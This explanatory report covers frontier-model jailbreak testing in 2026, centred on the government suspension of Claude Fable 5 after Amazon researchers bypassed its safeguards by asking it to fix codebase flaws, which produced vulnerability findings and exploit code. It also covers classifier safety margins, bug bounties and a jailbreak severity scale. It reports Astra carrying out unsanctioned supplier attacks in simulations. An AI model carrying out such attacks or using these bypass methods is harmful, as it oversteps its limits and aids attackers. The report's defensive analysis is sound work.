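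But AISI's testers took only hours to find jailbreaks that kept working through long tasks. The zero in OpenAI's test applies only to the attack that its search found and its engineers then fixed.

The published evidence on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes from OpenAI and private firms. OpenAI reports that its own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and that it then added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations were told which layer had blocked each attempt, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policy forbids and leave the model capable of doing the task, so minor jailbreaks did not count.

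This result is better than GPT-5.6's, but it came from different testers. As of 23 November 2026, AISI's red-team blog lists no jailbreak test of Astra or any later model. Its September post about Astra instead reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, compares products under the same conditions by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. But AISI had broken GPT-5.6 a few weeks earlier, so an expert team with inside information could still get through a model that withstood these attacks.

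Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against the newest models. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini. These rates don't measure how long it would take to find a universal jailbreak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

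Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none had found a universal jailbreak for hacking. By 12 June, Anthropic had received reports of some narrower jailbreaks, all of which it considered harmless or minor.

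Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic did not mention this in its first statement but did in its later account.

After learning of Amazon's report, the US government issued an export-control order on the afternoon of 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models remained available.

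Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and tested whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

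### Whether one jailbreak justified the order

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. This is only Anthropic's account, and the government may have had reasons it did not share.

Officials had a case for acting quickly. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. When officials heard of a bypass three days after launch, they could not know at first whether it was a small gap or the start of a universal jailbreak. But an order based on nationality was a poor response, because an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else.

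Anthropic's main objection was that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak would, if every company were held to the same standard, stop essentially all releases of new frontier models. AISI's results support this, since every system in its report would have failed a requirement that nobody can bypass a model's safeguards. The mathematical arguments against perfect filters suggest that future systems would struggle to meet it too. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

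The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because finding simple, already known vulnerabilities did not test what the same prompts could get the model to do on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any ability unique to its strongest model, but its account includes no results from harder targets.

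Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested both the original and the new versions of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions, including the one in place when the government issued its order, were "extraordinarily strong".

The new classifier's figure of over 99% comes from tests against the technique it was trained to stop, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles variations of that technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, but Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix therefore closed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but did little to keep that particular information from an attacker.

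### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor depends on its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
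|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

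The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. A jailbreak that unlocks only these requests gets the model to do something Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits that description. The exploit code is harder to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic says this was a borderline case involving only routine defensive work, and that much weaker models could write the same code.

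A simple model illustrates the benefit of the margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request and blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose a jailbreak disguises harmful requests well enough to lower their scores by 1.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
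|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

With the lower threshold, only 2.3% of disguised harmful requests get through, the same share that the higher threshold misses when requests are not disguised. However, the classifier also blocks seven times as many harmless requests. A better disguise could still defeat either setting, so the lower threshold makes an attack harder but does not rule one out.

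Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything at first, because the same work can serve medicine and weapons. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says refining the classifier before launch would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

The August update narrowed the biology margin. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the simple model, the aim was to move the two curves further apart so that the threshold could rise without letting more harmful requests through. Fable 5 can now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical tasks.

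The reduction of about 85% in biology fallbacks shows how much harmless use the old margin had blocked, but not whether protection stayed the same. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, though it does not report what share the classifier misses.

Virology, toxicology and molecule design remain blocked, so the model still isn't suitable for professional biology research or drug development. Companies are dealing with such users by checking who they are, Anthropic through a verification programme for life scientists and OpenAI through similar schemes for biologists and security professionals.

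In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit with its usual safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for verified defenders. Defenders use these exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose. Verification shifts some of the risk to the accounts, since an attacker who takes over a verified account gets its permissions.

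### Reporting jailbreaks and rating their severity

When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it opened a programme to collect reports of possible hacking-related jailbreaks through HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws to companies. Techniques that only make Claude reveal its system prompt do not count. The programme covers a model already in use, whereas Anthropic's earlier contests paid people to attack classifiers that were not yet protecting a product.

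Such programmes, often called bug bounties when they pay for reports, can help the developer block an attack before criminals learn of it. However, a jailbreak report is less useful than a report of an ordinary software bug, because fixing a bug usually removes it, while blocking one jailbreak can leave close variations working, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6.

Companies that receive many reports also need to decide which to handle first. Anthropic has been drafting a severity scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version soon after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

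- **Capability gain** ($g$) measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** ($b$) measures how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
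- **Ease of weaponization** ($w$) measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** ($d$) measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

If $B$ is the rule that converts a total into a level, the lowest level a jailbreak can receive is

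$$\text{CJS}_{\min} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0,\\ B(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0. \end{cases}$$

Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other open findings.

This discretion matters because adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. A secret, narrow and difficult jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability could score $4+0+0+0 = 4$. A weak jailbreak that scores 1 on every axis also totals 4, though few people would consider the two equally serious.

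Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In two of its hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model that month and uses it to discover the flaw. No other tool could have found it then, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. In the third example, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0.

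By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would probably rate as CJS-0 or close to it, since weaker models produced the same results. Comparing a jailbreak with what other models already allow is a sensible way to measure added harm, but it also suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale while dealing with the consequences of Amazon's report. The score depends largely on the baseline. If one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds less to what attackers can already do and gets a lower score. FAR.AI's results suggest that this could happen, since two of the four models it tested failed for less than $300.

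In September, OpenAI said that it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one that also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. The article compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

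A common rating would let companies and governments describe a jailbreak's severity in the same terms, but somebody would still have to decide what response each level justifies. Anthropic has committed to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. Its draft sets no level at which a government should withdraw a model, which was the question in June.
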